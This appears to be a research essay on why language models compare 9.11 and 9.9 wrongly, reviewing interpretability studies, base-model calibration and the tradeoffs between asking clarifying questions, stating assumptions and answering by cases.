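This is the best evidence that something like the component reading contributed to the error, but, as Meng and colleagues caution, silencing the neurons may only reduce distraction. The Bible-verse neurons could be adding noise to a comparison of decimals, or giving 11 a slight advantage over 8, without the model treating the question as one about verses. An anecdote about the same tool fits the distraction account. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, asked Llama how many rs are in "berry", and it answered zero. Llama is very unlikely to have read this as a question about money, yet it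 correctly answered two after the commenter silenced neurons related to currency and Indian cities ("Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees).

The starting score of 55% is also hard to interpret. The model may have been close to guessing, or it may have always followed the component rule, which would give a similar score on some sets of questions. One such set is every pair of decimals with the same whole-number part in which one has a digit from 1 to 9 after the point and the other has a number from 10 to 99. Excluding ties such as 9.1 and 9.10, the component rule gives the right answer for 441 of the 801 pairs, or 55%. A different mix of pairs would give a different figure, so we would need results broken down by pair to distinguish guessing from a consistent wrong rule.

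Whatever the neurons were doing, they account for only part of the problem. The number of wrong answers fell from about 580 to about 310, which is still more than half the original number.

### The same question in different formats

The other study of the model, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. With the chat template, or with "Q:" and "A:" around the question, the model nearly always answered 9.11. In a plain format ending in "Answer:", it always answered 9.8. If this is right, the model could compare the two decimals, but something about the other two formats stopped it. Neither a "Q:" nor a chat template suggests that the user means software versions, so a sensible change of reading is an unlikely explanation.

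Sandoval then looked for the cause in the model's *attention heads*, which let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Copying the output of the heads in layer 10 from the plain format into the question-and-answer format corrected the error, and copying it the other way caused the error. The same procedure in layers 9 and 11 did nothing useful. This would be good evidence that the format influences the answer through layer 10, at least for this one question.

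However, the paper's statistics are much weaker than they look. Sandoval reports 1,000 runs per format and a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair. But the runs were at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same answer, and a thousand runs provide about as much evidence as one. The paper also gives the error rate with the chat template as 100% in one place and 95% in another, and 95% is hard to explain if the runs were deterministic.

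The error also failed to appear for most of the other numbers Sandoval tried:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Corrected the answer |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | None |

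The text says the repair works whenever the error occurs and puts this at 80% of the pairs. In these results, the error occurred for two of the five pairs, and the repair worked for one. The component reading and the faulty decimal rule would both put 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4. The model got all three of these pairs right, so it can't have been applying either rule to every pair. Both failures involve .11, which would fit interference from an association with that string, but two cases are far too few to establish this.

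Sandoval's paper also has an appendix that prints the question-and-answer prompt, which is supposed to fail, as the plain prompt, which is supposed to succeed. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads in layer 10, but in the abstract that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The paper emphasises the difference between even and odd heads, but a head's number is an arbitrary label, and it would be surprising if a model's arithmetic depended on it.

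Sandoval's comparison of base and fine-tuned models needs the same caution, because some of its error rates can't have come from the procedure as described. Sandoval says each model had ten runs on the same prompt, which can only give multiples of 10%. Yet the paper reports error rates of 95% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for the fine-tuned version. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the rate falls from 80% to 5% after fine-tuning. If these figures were reliable, they would suggest that fine-tuning can either remove the error or leave it in place, depending on the developer.

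The remaining claim, that one small model answered one question differently in different formats, is plausible and easy to check. Models are often this sensitive to format, so a model's answer to a single prompt is weak evidence of what it can do.

### Asking about versions explicitly

If chatbots answered 9.11 because they treated the numbers as versions, they should do well when a user actually asks about versions. Yet in Liang's small test of July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both compared the numbers as decimals when asked "which version is bigger". Liang suspects that developers had corrected the original error by biasing their models towards mathematics. The test used newer models than those that failed in 2024, so it can't show how the earlier ones interpreted the question. Liang's company also sells software for comparing models, the post doesn't say how many times the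 test was run, and "bigger" is an odd word for versions, which can also differ in file size.

A larger study, *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tested what six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, knew about software versions in June 2026. Each of its 240 questions named a packaging system, such as Python's, and asked whether a certain version met a certain requirement, such as being at least 2.0 and below 3. Two independent programs had to agree on the answer to every question. Every model scored between 92% and 100% in each of the three plainest categories, which had 28 questions in total, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to Liang was probably not due to general ignorance of version numbers.

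The models scored between 80% and 91% overall and did worse with less familiar rules. In Rust's packaging system, for example, ">1" means 2.0.0 or later, but models commonly accepted 1.0.5. Adding the relevant rule to the prompt raised overall accuracy to between 91% and 100%. Telling the models to work through the question in steps hardly helped. Chen and Liu conclude that the models probably knew the rules but failed to apply them, though they acknowledge that the prompt may have taught the models something new.

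Chen and Liu's questions do not quite test the 9.11 case, because checking a requirement is different from saying which of two bare numerals is later. But together with Liang's result, they suggest that a model can have learned how version numbers work and still compare them as decimals when the prompt says only "version". For such a model, asking the user which reading they intend would help little unless the reply also led it to apply the right rule.

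## When asking is better than answering

Even a model that can compare 9.11 and 9.9 correctly under either reading may not know which reading the user has in mind. The argument that it should ask goes like this:

1. The question has two readings with different answers.
2. The model cannot know which one the user means.
3. A wrong guess is costly.
4. Therefore, the model should ask.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because asking has drawbacks too, and a model can often address the ambiguity in its answer instead of asking.

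### Are the premises true?

Without context, "Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?" has two readings with different answers, but many similar-looking questions don't. For example, 9.95 is bigger than 9.9 as a decimal and later as a version, so a model comparing them has no reason to ask what the user means. Asking anyway would be *over-asking*, which means asking when the intended reading is already clear or when the user's reply wouldn't change the answer.

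A model can't be certain what a user means by this or any other question. It can only estimate how likely each reading is. In the invented example earlier, the probability of the component reading was about 1% for a general chatbot and 47% in a conversation about Python releases.

A model can sometimes find out what the user means without asking. A coding *agent*, a model that can read files and run programs to carry out a task, could open a project's settings and see that 3.11 is the Python release it uses. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public document about how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web first, and to ask the user only if they are still unsure.

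The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone testing the chatbot already knows the answer and loses only some trust in the chatbot. A pupil might lose a mark. Someone who installs the wrong release on a company's server might lose a day's work.

### Four kinds of reply

A model that recognises both readings can guess one without saying so, or it can ask a clarifying question. It can also make a *stated assumption*, naming the reading it uses for its answer, or give an *answer by cases*, with one answer for each plausible reading.

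Let p be the probability that the user means decimals, and suppose that a model that guesses will guess decimals. The expected loss from each reply is then:

| Reply | Example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 9.9. | (1 − p)L |
| Clarifying question | Do you mean decimals or version numbers? | c |
| Stated assumption | As decimals, 9.9 is bigger. | s + (1 − p)r |
| Answer by cases | 9.9 is the bigger decimal, but 9.11 is the later version. | d |

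L is the loss when the user comes away with the wrong answer. The loss from asking, c, is the time the user spends reading the question, replying and waiting. The loss from answering by cases, d, is the effort of reading both answers and picking the right one. The loss from stating an assumption, s, is the effort of reading a few extra words. If the assumption is wrong, r is the loss that remains after the user has had a chance to correct it.

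Stating an assumption is useful because it usually reduces the average loss from a wrong guess from L to a smaller value, r. A user who wanted to know which release is later can read "as decimals", see what went wrong and reply. Suppose that L is 1, that having to correct the model is a loss of 0.2, and that one user in eight overlooks the words and accepts the wrong answer. Then r is 7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.3.

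These formulas hold only if the model answers correctly once it has the right reading. If it compares decimals wrongly, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did, asking only raises the total loss from L to c + L. Stating the assumed reading would at least expose the mistake, because "As decimals, 9.11 is bigger" is clearly wrong, while "9.11" on its own could be a correct answer about versions.

### Three worked cases

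The numbers below are invented, and in all three cases c = 0.2, d = 0.1 and s = 0.02.

In the first case, a user types the bare question into a chatbot. The probability of the decimal reading is 0.95, which allows for more ambiguity than the earlier estimate of 0.99. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and r is 0.3.

The second case is the same except that the readings are equally likely, as they nearly are in the conversation about Python.

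In the third case, a user tells an agent to install the later of two releases, 9.9 and 9.11, of an old in-house Perl program. Perl's older style treats release numbers much like decimals, and the agent is 95% sure that the program follows it. The installation converts the company's only copy of a database to a new format and can't be undone, so L is 20. If the agent announced its assumption while installing, the user's correction would come too late, so r is also 20. The agent can't answer by cases because it can install only one release.

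| Case | Silent guess | Clarifying question | Stated assumption | Answer by cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chat question | 0.05 | 0.20 | **0.035** | 0.10 |
| Evenly split readings | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | **0.10** |
| Irreversible installation | 1.00 | **0.20** | 1.02 | Not available |

For the bare chat question, asking is the worst of the four replies. This result is fairly robust, since asking would become the best reply only if the penalty for a clarifying question were below 0.035, about a sixth of the assumed figure. The stated assumption's advantage over the answer by cases is less secure. Both replies fit in one short sentence here, and the answer by cases would be better if reading the second answer took the user almost no effort.

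The best reply also depends on how likely the component reading is. With the same penalties for chat, the best reply is a silent guess below about 3%, a stated assumption from there to about 27%, and an answer for each reading from about 27% to 50%. At the earlier estimate of 1%, the model should just answer "9.9". In the conversation about Python, it should give both answers.

With these penalties, asking is never the best reply, however the probabilities are split. Stating an assumption loses at most 0.17, when the readings are equally likely, which is less than the 0.2 lost by asking. If the only alternative were a silent guess, a model should ask whenever the less likely reading has more than a 20% chance of being right.

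### When the other replies fail

Asking is best when a model has to commit to one reading and a correction would come too late or be too much trouble. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, gives an everyday example. If an assistant isn't sure whom to phone, asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. The assistant can't sensibly call both, and it can't undo the call once the wrong person has answered.

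In the installation case, asking is better than guessing if the other reading has more than a 1% chance (0.2/20) of being correct. So a doubt that a chatbot should ignore when answering the bare question can justify asking before an irreversible action.

Long tasks can justify a question even if everything can be undone. If an agent is about to spend an hour sorting a catalogue of 2,000 numbered items, a wrong assumption wastes the hour, and covering each interpretation means doing the job twice. The user would probably prefer a short question at the start. OpenAI also suggests asking while starting on the preliminary work, which reduces the delay.

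An agent can sometimes make a mistake less harmful instead of asking. OpenAI tells its models to consider backing things up before an irreversible step. Suppose backing up the database would reduce r from 20 to 0.3. The expected loss from going ahead under a stated assumption would then be 0.035 plus whatever the backup itself adds, so going ahead would be better than asking if the backup added less than 0.165.

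A question is only useful if the user can answer it. The person who ordered the installation may not know which numbering style the program follows, and would have to guess or find out. In that case the agent should look for the dates of the two releases, or ask who would know.

### The cost of interrupting people

Designers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that examined the email a user had open and could create calendar appointments for meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted it to do this. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and drafted the appointment if it was high.

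Horvitz worked out the two cut-offs by comparing expected utilities. Each option has one utility if the user wants the meeting scheduled and another if not, and the best option is the one with the highest average, weighted by the probabilities. Doing nothing is best when the user is unlikely to want the meeting, and acting is best when the user is likely to want it. Asking is rarely the best option in either situation, but it is seldom very bad, so it can have the highest average when the program is unsure. If interruptions become more disruptive, the range in which the program should ask gets narrower and may disappear.

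The timing of a question matters too. LookOut waited before offering help, because an offer is more disruptive while the user is still reading the message. It learned how long to wait from how long the user normally spent on messages of different lengths. Timing is less of a problem for a chatbot, because a user who has just sent a question expects a reply. But the user of an agent working in the background has probably moved on to something else, so a question may interrupt other work or go unanswered for hours while the agent waits.

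The penalty for asking also adds up over many users. If 100 people ask a chatbot the bare question and it asks each of them what they mean, the total penalty is 20 at the values above. If it answers "9.9" instead, about one of them gets the wrong answer, for a total penalty of about 1.

Too many questions can also make each one less useful. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. An agent that has asked about a dozen harmless details may get an automatic "yes" when it asks about the database. The formula for asking doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the user reads the question and answers accurately.

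Combining questions can reduce the problem. In an OpenAI example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with a short plan that includes the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a preference for non-stop flights. It then asks for corrections before booking anything. The user can check all the assumptions at once, with little more effort than answering one question.

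### Differences between users

The same words can need clarifying for one user and not for another. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studied subjective descriptions, such as "originality", that people use to tell a computer what kind of text they want. For example, two people might ask for articles about tennis, one to follow the professional tour and the other to improve their own technique. In a preliminary study, participants agreed on which descriptions were more open to interpretation. This suggests that a system can estimate how open a request is in general, but would need to know something about the user to tell whether a question is necessary.

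For 9.11 and 9.9, a user's history can change p. A chatbot that remembers that a user manages software releases should give the component reading more weight than it would for a stranger. But that user might be helping a child with decimals, so the topic of the current conversation is usually better evidence than the user's job.

Users also differ in how much a clarifying question inconveniences them. Someone typing at a desk can answer in a second, but a driver using a voice assistant may find even a short exchange annoying. Wrong answers also do more harm to some users than to others. An experienced programmer who asks about software versions and gets an answer about decimals will probably notice straight away, but a beginner may not know that release 3.11 comes after 3.9 and may install the wrong one. Stating an assumption works less well for the beginner, because the user has to recognise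 the mistake.

Another difficulty, which Holter and colleagues point out, is that people may discover what they mean only when they see how a system has applied their description. Someone asked to define "originality" in advance may answer poorly, but a provisional ranking of essays gives them something to disagree with. This is a reason to attempt an answer first, but it hardly applies to 9.11 and 9.9, because nearly everyone who asks knows whether they mean decimals.

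### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec has put more emphasis on stating assumptions over time. In the first version, the relevant heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). In the second, the heading began with "State assumptions" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The October 2025 version kept those words and put "Consider uncertainty" in front of them. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, but the summary of that revision in its *Model Release Notes* lists no changes to the advice on asking.

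In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, they should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. Instead of asking a trivial question, a model may do better to make an assumption that the user can correct. These are defaults, so a user who prefers to be asked first can say so.

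The examples show how OpenAI applies this advice:

| Request | What OpenAI wants | What OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester | Asking which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams, or use what the model remembers about the user | Guessing a team without any context |
| Translating code, with only code allowed in the reply | Translate it and note the assumed environment in a comment | Asking where the code will run |
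| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine | Guessing ibuprofen |

The first two examples look inconsistent, since both involve a name that several things share. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the loss formulas suggest a reason. Rochester in New York is the larger and better-known city, so the guess is likely to be right. The San Francisco Giants (baseball) and the New York Giants (American football) both have so many fans that neither is a safe guess. An answer covering each case would also be very long, because it would have to list every player on both teams and on the Japanese team of the same name. The pill example is simpler, because a wrong guess could harm someone.

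In the code example, the reply may go straight into another program, and a question would break that program. Asking therefore does far more harm there than in a conversation. The comment inside the code works well because it records the assumption for any programmer who reads the code later, without affecting how the code runs.

OpenAI doesn't discuss 9.11 and 9.9, but the question, asked without context, resembles the Rochester example. One reading is much more likely than the other and a mistake would do little harm, so the same advice would favour answering "9.9", perhaps with a mention of decimals.

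Anthropic's advice is less detailed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". "Genuine" probably refers to cases in which no reading is clearly the most plausible. If Claude had to ask whenever a question had two readings, as the one about 9.11 and 9.9 does, it could never act on the most plausible one. The document also lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary in simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

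In one example, they recommend an answer that covers both readings of an instruction. A company that uses Claude in its product has told it to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The company may have wanted English whatever the customer's language, or it may have wanted formality and not thought about French speakers. If the rest of the instructions don't make clear which it meant, Claude might reply formally in both English and French. Claude can't realistically ask the company, because it is supposed to assume that nobody from the company is following the conversation.

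Developers also make agents ask for permission, which is different from asking what the user means. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, the coding agent Claude Code can read files without asking by default but needs approval before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. A request for permission can reveal a misunderstanding, but only if it shows how the agent has interpreted the user's instructions. For example, "Install release 9.9, which I take to be later than 9.11?" lets the user spot a mistake that they could miss if the agent asked only "Run the installer?"

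Models may not follow published advice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 points from the *Model Spec*, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, while two later models scored 84% and 87%. These totals cover everything from honesty to writing style, so a model could score well and still handle ambiguous questions badly. The test also left out agents, for which the decision to ask often matters most. Holter and colleagues reviewed research on clarifying questions and concluded that models still rarely ask them in practice.

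## What a base model does with an ambiguous question

A base model continues a document, so it has no user to ask what a question means. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of a prompt that requests a recipe for tiramisu. A base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe, because the document could easily be a list of such requests. Its response to "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" likewise depends on the kinds of document in which that question is likely to appear.

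### A mixture of documents

Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and z the kind of document the prompt comes from. A base model's output can then be written as an average over kinds of document:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

The sum runs over every z. P(z | x) is how likely each kind of document is given the prompt, and P(y | x, z) is how likely the continuation is in that kind of document. The idea comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which argues that pretraining teaches a model to infer hidden features of a document, such as the usual order of facts in a biography. The paper supports this with a proof and experiments on a small artificial dataset, so for large models the formula is a useful description but not an established mechanism.

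Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bare question could come from three kinds of document:

| Kind of document | Probability | Continues with 9.9 | Continues with 9.11 | Continues with another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths worksheet | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Software changelog | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| List of quiz questions | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are

P(9.9) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.671

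P(9.11) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.229

P(another question) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Most of the 0.229 for 9.11 comes from changelogs, where it is the right answer, but 0.035 comes from worksheets, where it is a mistake. The total alone doesn't show this split, because a model that gave no probability to changelogs but got about a quarter of its worksheet comparisons wrong would produce nearly the same three totals.

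One line of preceding text can change the result completely. Suppose the line "Release notes" comes before the question, and that this line is 100 times as likely in a changelog as in either of the other documents. Multiplying the changelog's weight by 100 and rescaling gives it a probability of 0.96. A heading such as "Comparing decimals" might favour worksheets by the same factor:

| Line before the question | 9.9 | 9.11 | Another question |
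|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 0.229 | 0.100 |
| Release notes | 0.061 | 0.934 | 0.005 |
| Comparing decimals | 0.946 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

After the decimals heading, nearly all of the probability the model still assigns to 9.11 comes from mistakes. Adding context therefore helps separate ambiguity from error, much as adding "as decimals" to the question does with a chatbot.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model instead settles on the single most likely kind of document and ignores the rest. With no preceding line, such a model would treat the question as part of a worksheet and answer 9.9 with a probability of 0.95. As evidence for a changelog built up, its answers would change suddenly.

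### Getting a base model to ask

A base model often produces question marks, but few belong to clarifying questions. In the example above, it writes another question, such as "Which is bigger, 3.4 or 3.25?", 10% of the time, because quiz questions follow one another. A researcher who counted question marks would wrongly conclude that the model asks for clarification.

A prompt can make a real clarifying question likely by imitating a conversation in which someone asks such questions. For example, the prompt could be a transcript from a library help desk. A visitor asks when the library closes, and the librarian gives the time. Another visitor asks for *Emma*, and the librarian asks whether they want the novel or the film. If the next visitor asks whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, a base model may well write the librarian's next line as a question about whether these are decimals or section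 numbers. It may then write the visitor's reply too, because both sides of the conversation are text to continue. The software has to stop the model after the librarian's line so that a real person can answer.

The examples need to include clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. In tests by Yuchi and colleagues, the base models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B superficially imitated a single worked example and ignored the numbers. A base model that sees only examples of asking for clarification might similarly ask for it on every question.

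Base models seem to need little help to produce sensible replies. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether models assigned a higher probability to the right reply to an instruction than to a good reply to a different one. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and a fine-tuned version 77.4%. The researchers then trained the base model on replies alone, without the instructions, and a judge preferred its output to that of a conventionally fine-tuned model 43% of the time. The unmodified base model won only 2.4% of these comparisons. Three handwritten rules raised this to 24.4% by making the base model stop sooner, repeat itself less and use 15 particular words more or less often. Asking for clarification may also need little training, but these experiments didn't test it.

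Some tasks don't need a conversation. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) tested a base model's recall of facts by having it complete sentences, and tested the fine-tuned version on the same facts through a chat interface. The base model scored 0.116 higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing answers. The result shows that a base model can look much less capable than it is if researchers test it only with chat questions. It doesn't show that fine-tuning erased any facts, because the training and the prompt format both differed.

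Researchers also have to find the answer within the base model's text. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) used a small language model to extract each final answer, and hid the original question from it so that it couldn't solve the problem itself. For an ambiguous question, researchers would need to record both the answer and the reading that the surrounding text supports.

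### An early test of ambiguous tasks

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's base models with models that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Its test, AmbiBench, used sentences with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The model had to label each sentence X or Y according to one of the features.

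In one experiment, the prompt had two labelled examples that were consistent with either feature, so only the instruction could show which one mattered. When the instruction named the feature, human participants were nearly perfect, and the best models trained on human feedback came close. The base model davinci, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly. When the instruction didn't name the feature, nobody could be expected to beat chance on most of the tasks, but several base models did worse than chance because they often wrote something other than the labels X or Y, such as Z.

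In another experiment, the models saw up to 20 labelled examples, which gradually ruled out one of the features. Training on human feedback made the largest model much more accurate but the much smaller curie less accurate. The best model, text-davinci-002, outperformed the human participants, though every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner. By the 20th example, even the smallest models always wrote X or Y, so their remaining errors weren't due to the output format.

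Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and it caught up with text-davinci-002 on the two tasks it had not seen. The same amount of training on unambiguous examples didn't help. This is good evidence that davinci had lagged because it lacked practice with ambiguity.

However, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes or training data of its human-feedback models, so factors other than human feedback may explain part of their advantage. AmbiBench also allowed only two replies, so models couldn't ask clarifying questions. It measured how well they infer what someone wants from the evidence already available.

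Newer base models also write things that the task doesn't call for. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) gave unfinished sentences to eight pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and its fine-tuned version. In one example, Tommy takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the sentence stops just before the colour. The base models gave the two colours a combined probability of 30% to 54%, compared with 54% to 100% for the fine-tuned versions. Some of the remaining probability may have gone to sensible continuations that the researchers didn't count. When the sentence called for a number from a stated range, the base models gave the valid numbers a combined probability of 82% to 96%.

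### Is the spread of answers uncertainty about the user?

A base model's spread of probabilities, such as 0.671 for 9.9 and 0.229 for 9.11, may be a poor guide to when a chatbot should ask what the user means. The probabilities depend on which documents contain the question, and chatbot users may differ from the people who wrote those documents. In the invented example, a fifth of the documents are changelogs, while the earlier estimate was that about 1% of people asking a general chatbot mean components. The spread also includes mistakes and continuations that aren't answers.

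A model's probabilities can also be wrong when the text states the odds exactly. In Lovering and colleagues' marble example, the chance of red is 50.2%, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Every fine-tuned model they tested was poorly calibrated, and on questions with two options, each did worse than a rule that always gave 70% to the more common option. The base models' scores are hard to interpret because those models gave so little probability to either colour.

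### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this for the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence.

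In more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many fine-tuned models were overconfident. When base models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was often right even when it made up a modest share of their 50 replies to a question.

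Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the way pretraining works. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% whenever it is right only 60% of the time, and that there is just one alternative. Its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They did not prove that pretraining always finds these improvements, but their experiments support that claim. Preference optimisation and RLVR reward good replies instead of accurate probabilities, so this argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

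Other papers report similar results. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that fine-tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, whichever training data the developers used. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reviews earlier research, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and also concludes that base models are better calibrated.

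None of this shows that a base model's spread of answers matches how often users mean each reading. Nakkiran and colleagues used questions with one correct answer each and measured how often the model was right. They also put five examples in every prompt, which made it clear that a short answer should follow. The bare question about 9.11 and 9.9 has two readings and no examples before it. Researchers would need a large set of ambiguous questions from real users, along with what each user meant, to test calibration about intent.

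### Narrower answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models also give less varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten replies to each of 200 questions from the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. It grouped each question's replies by shared pairs of neighbouring words and found an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the fine-tuned one. The paper attributes the base model's variety to differences in content, but this method would probably separate "It's 9.9" from "The larger number is 9.9", so some of the difference must be in wording.

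Tests with numbers avoid that problem. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tested which of 30 whole numbers models choose when asked to pick one. A model with no preference would pick each number 3.3% of the time. The base version of Gemma 2 2B came fairly close, giving its most likely choice, 20, a probability of 5.0%. In every pair of models measured, fine-tuning narrowed the choice, sometimes until the model always picked the same number. The base model's probabilities didn't show which number that would be. If the same is true of ambiguous questions, a base model that prefers 9.9 could have a fine-tuned version that doesn't. But it may not be true of decimal comparisons, because developers train models to get those right, while picking a number has no right answer.

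Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers by narrowing their range. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) compared three pairs of base and fine-tuned models on producing random values from a described distribution. The base models' values were more varied, but some were impossible under the description. Fine-tuning reduced these errors but often also reduced variety.

A model that gives less varied answers may still be able to produce the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to write 20 random values in one list. The fine-tuned version matched all five target distributions closely, and the base version matched three of them about as well. So a fine-tuned model that answers "9.9" every time might still give both readings if asked to list them.

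*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) suggests that base models already have narrow sets of replies, and that fine-tuning reaches them by favouring a few opening words, such as "Sure". "Sure" is much more likely in a conversation with an assistant than in a changelog or a list of quiz questions, so once it appears, the other kinds of document become improbable.

### Base models that have already seen chats

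The difference between base and fine-tuned models is less clear than it used to be. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instructions and replies in pretraining data, so they repeated their main experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately added such data, and got similar results. The web also contains a growing amount of chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because newer ones such as Llama may have learned from other models' output.

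If the pretraining data include many conversations with assistants, a base model may answer an ambiguous question or ask a clarifying question without any fine-tuning. People have also written widely about the 9.11 question since July 2024. A newer base model might continue the question with "9.9" because it has learned the correction, or with "9.11" because articles about the episode quote the chatbots' mistake.

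### Published results on 9.11 and similar pairs

There seem to be no published results for base models on 9.11 and 9.9 themselves. The closest are Sandoval's for 9.8 and 9.11, which cover six pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Apart from the two pairs described earlier, the reported error rates are:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 90% | 95% |
| Gemma-1B | 85% | 10% |
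| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 25% |

These error rates, like Sandoval's others, can't have come from the procedure the paper describes, so they don't support any conclusion about base models. The paper also doesn't report how many of the base models' replies were answers at all.

Researchers could easily run a better test on any open base model by ending the prompt with "Answer: 9." and reading the probability of each possible next token. Comparing the results with no heading, a decimals heading and a release-notes heading would show how much of the probability of 9.11 depends on context and how much remains when the text clearly calls for decimals.

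## How fine-tuning changes the handling of ambiguity

Unlike a base model, a fine-tuned model has a user it can ask. The usual rewards favour answering straight away, but the evidence is mixed on whether every stage of fine-tuning makes clarifying questions rarer. Training on checkable answers does seem to make models answer when they shouldn't, while SFT and preference optimisation can make clarifying questions more or less common, depending on the examples developers use.

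### Why the usual rewards favour answering

The judges in preference optimisation usually don't see how the conversation would continue. The benefit of a clarifying question comes later, when the user explains what they meant and gets the right answer. A judge who has decimals in mind will see "9.9" as a finished answer and a clarifying question as a delay.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in UltraFeedback, a public collection of machine-generated preference judgments. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Since each comparison has one of each, a reply containing a question was preferred about 43% of the time. That is a modest disadvantage, and it may not apply to clarifying questions in particular, because the researchers counted questions of every kind, including offers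 such as "Would you like an example?"

Clarifying questions do even worse under RLVR. Suppose an answer key accepts only one reading of an ambiguous question, and a model guesses that reading with probability p. If the reward is 1 for matching the key and 0 otherwise, guessing earns p on average and asking earns nothing, so guessing is better however small p is.

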